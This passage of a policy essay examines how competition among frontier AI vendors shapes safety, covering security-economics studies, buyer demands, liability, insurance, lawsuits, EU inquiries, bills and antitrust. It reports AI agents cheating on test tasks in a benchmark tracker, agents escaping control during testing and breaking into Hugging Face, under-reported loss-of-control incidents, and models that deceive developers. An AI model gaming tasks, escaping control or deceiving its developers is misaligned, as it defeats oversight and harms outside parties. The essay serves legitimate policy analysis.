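A study of browsers found nearly the opposite. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, examined 586 flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors responded faster when the market was more concentrated, but a very dominant vendor was slower. In Jo's model, a vendor's security effort is proportional to

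√((1 − B)(n − 1))/n,

where n is the number of vendors and B is the share of users who never switch. A monopolist makes no effort at all. Two vendors each make more effort than five would, by a quarter, since each can win a larger share of the users who are willing to move. If three-quarters of users never switch, effort halves.

Arora and colleagues counted vendors with the same flaw across many kinds of software between 2000 and 2003, while Jo looked at one market with free products. Although the studies measure different things, together they suggest that a vendor needs some serious rivals and some customers who are ready to leave, but that more rivals may make little difference. The market for frontier models seems to meet both conditions reasonably well, since it had three leaders at the end of 2026 and many businesses could switch fairly easily.

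Fast repairs don't prove that a product was safe at release, because being able to patch later gives vendors a reason to release early, as *Sell First, Fix Later* shows in its model. Vendors have no complete patch for prompt injection, however quickly they respond.

### What business buyers ask for

Business buyers have changed what AI vendors offer, at least on data handling. In May 2023 Samsung banned tools like ChatGPT on company devices after staff pasted confidential code into ChatGPT, which several banks had already restricted. That August OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise with a promise not to train its models on customers' business data. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to make the promise, and competing vendors now offer similar terms.

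Buyers can write promises about data into a contract much more easily than they can specify how well an agent must resist attacks that haven't been invented yet. In an open letter to suppliers in April 2025, Patrick Opet, the head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, complained that fierce competition had led software companies to put new features ahead of security, and asked them to give security at least equal priority. That one of the world's largest banks had to ask in public suggests that its purchasing power alone has not been enough.

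Other evidence on whether customers reward security is mixed. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic has the largest share of business spending on API access, and Anthropic also does best on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. But it is popular with programmers for other reasons, and nobody seems to have published a study linking vendors' attack rates to their later sales. Most of what US companies spend on open models goes to Chinese ones, despite official warnings about their security, which suggests that price often matters more to buyers than security.

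Public rankings might help buyers who care about security but can't judge it themselves. In early December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. A purchasing manager can easily understand differences this large, and a vendor near the bottom has to explain its result to customers.

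The tracker makes conduct more visible, but it ranks models rather than companies. Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, more than any other model in the reported results, so a customer who picks Google for its better score and then chooses the cheaper model gets one that behaves very differently. The tests also took place before most buyers knew about them, and vendors have a reason to train for a published score once sales depend on it.

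A useful AI ranking has to keep changing its tests, because scores can improve more than the thing they are supposed to measure. Restaurant hygiene grades are an example. Los Angeles County made restaurants display them in 1998, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and fewer people went to the hospital with food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found no convincing effect on illness.

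### Liability and its upper limit

Rankings do not help a stranger whom an agent harms, because the stranger never chose a vendor. Liability can help by making the vendor pay for more of the harm. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that a defective product or an especially dangerous activity caused the harm.

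Florida's claims against OpenAI include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance over harm to ChatGPT users, and the state blames the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race," according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The quotation is a lawyer's allegation about motive, not evidence of it, but the state may obtain internal documents during the case that would be better evidence.

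A vendor can also argue that its competitors were no more careful, which US courts have long treated as relevant but not decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few owners supplied them at the time. Under the same principle, AI vendors can't lower the legal standard of care simply by all taking fewer precautions.

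Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm when the damage could exceed what it can pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a vendor could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the vendor can expect to pay only $100 million. A $300 million safeguard that removes the risk would be well worth it for society, but a vendor that cared only about profit would not buy it, even if the courts worked perfectly.

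### What insurers could add

An insurer takes over part of a company's potential losses in exchange for a premium. By itself this weakens the company's incentive to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. But the insurer has money at stake, so it may inspect the company, charge more for risky conduct or refuse coverage.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers' efforts to improve safety outweigh the moral hazard of insurance. Trout expects insurers to improve safety less for ordinary product accidents, because customers already put some pressure on the seller, and more for rare disasters that harm outsiders. A prompt injection that harms the user who bought the agent is closer to an ordinary product accident, while an escaped agent that attacks another company is closer to a disaster that harms outsiders.

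Competition can also undermine insurance. Critics of this approach cite insurers that charged too little for risk to win market share, or that asked only for paperwork. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement that the few major AI developers insure themselves against catastrophes with a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. An insurer owned by just one developer would not qualify. Trout has a stake in the subject because he works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

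American nuclear power shows how shared liability can work. Each plant's operator carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to worry about the others' carelessness. A similar pool for AI would give OpenAI and Anthropic each a reason to want better security at the other.

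Even so, every policy has a limit. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, around a thousand times the $300 million figure. Victims and taxpayers bear any loss beyond the policy limit and the company's own wealth. Insurance can still make large accidents less likely through inspections.

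### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how strictly it controlled such tests.

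OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the figures are right, the investigation has already revealed more about OpenAI's conduct than the company's own reports did.

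Bonta's claims rest on two general laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. The first carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents and fined both OpenAI entities the maximum for each, the total would be $400,000, about five minutes of the company's sales at its August rate. Courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation, as a California appeals court did in a 2022 case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, where it upheld penalties of $302 million.

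The other remedies could matter more. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which would reduce the reward for speed. It also wants a court order to end the practices, so a judge might eventually supervise how OpenAI tests its models. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General says the aim is that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

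California Attorney General Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

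His complaint about being singled out is a weak legal defense, but it reflects a drawback of lawsuits. A court order that slowed OpenAI's testing would not bind Google or Anthropic, and they might gain customers from it. They would still have reason to fear a similar case, and could improve their own controls to avoid one.

### The European inquiries

In October, the European Commission asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins by their agents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

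The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's August sales rate, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion. A fine that large would make the company bear more of the harm from an ordinary security failure, though not from a catastrophe.

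These cases may fall outside the law, because the act exempts research and testing that takes place before a model goes on sale. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that a failure to assess risks during internal research might still count as a violation. If the act is interpreted more narrowly, vendors will face few duties when they rush pre-release testing, even though their duties at release are strict.

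### Rules for every rival

A law that covers all vendors avoids slowing one while the others carry on. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule did. The table compares the main laws and the bills before Congress in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Main requirement | Incentive it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, subject to inspection and fines | Share of harm and visibility | In force, with Commission powers since August |
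| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Visibility | In force since January |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, with a government power to block dangerous models | Visibility, and the reward for speed if the government blocks a model | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Reward for speed | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability to third parties and possible limits on progress | All three | Discussion draft |

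Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), a large developer that breaks its own safety framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It can still loosen the framework to match a less careful rival, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

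The law's definition of a reportable incident also has gaps. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. This may help explain why Bonta based his case on older and broader laws.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

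The MONITOR Act would most directly reduce the reward for speed. A vendor that skipped safety tests to launch before a competitor would gain nothing if the regulator refused approval. Vendors could still race to apply first, so the benefit depends on whether the regulator has enough staff to examine each model properly and the authority to make a company wait.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the leading vendors would probably release several generations of models in that time. Congress may also pass none of these bills. Eleven other AI measures had cleared committee by mid-September without reaching the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

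### Agreements among competitors

Companies could write common rules themselves. An industry standards body is under discussion, and its effect would depend on its powers. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance and helps its members share information about threats, but it can't punish a member that ignores its advice. FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, can fine and expel its members, because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. A body with similar powers could take away the profit from neglecting safety, in addition to making companies' conduct more visible, which is mostly what a body like the forum does.

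Antitrust law limits the safety rules that competitors can agree on by themselves. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. Agreeing on how to test for dangerous abilities usually carries fairly little legal risk, since it doesn't stop anyone from selling a better product. An agreement by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to release a stronger model before June would be much riskier, because it would resemble a cartel's limit on production.

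Good intentions may not protect vendors from antitrust law if they agree on common safety rules. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court did not accept that competition itself was bad for public safety, and said that such objections belonged in Congress.

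An antitrust exemption for the kind of pacing Amodei proposes would have to let rivals agree on minimum safeguards and a maximum rate of progress, and share the test results needed to check compliance. Agreements on prices, wages and customers could remain illegal. The exemption would reduce the reward for speed, since a firm could slow down knowing that the others had to do the same.

The Defense Production Act already offers a narrower route by giving companies an antitrust defense when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An agreement on pacing would stretch the act, which Congress wrote to increase production, but the act shows that an antitrust exemption can require a government official to be present when competitors coordinate.

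### The charge that common rules protect incumbents

Several critics think leading AI companies want rules because rules would keep out competitors. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture AI regulation, and warned that they would destroy open-weight AI. David Sacks has made the same charge against Anthropic since 2025. Both critics had a stake in the debate, since Meta was then publishing open-weight models and Sacks is a technology investor.

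The economic argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.05% of sales for a company with $40 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. A licensing rule could hurt open-weight developers even more. They can't take back a released model or monitor its users, so a regulator may refuse to approve their models for lacking safeguards that only a closed vendor could provide. Customers would then lose the cheapest alternatives to the incumbents.

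Supporters of regulation reply that a law can exempt small companies. SB 53 imposes most of its duties only on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and whose models exceed a computing-power threshold. Incumbents also have not acted as if every rule helped them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The charge that regulation protects incumbents is therefore a weak objection to disclosure rules but a serious one to licensing.

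Incumbents can also push for a law that is too mild. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft reads as if the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns, and that it might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

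Agreements among rivals can hold safety back. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, partly by agreeing that none would install it before the others. They settled without admitting guilt. An antitrust exemption for AI vendors could guard against a repeat by allowing them to agree on minimum safety measures but not to cap what any of them does beyond that.
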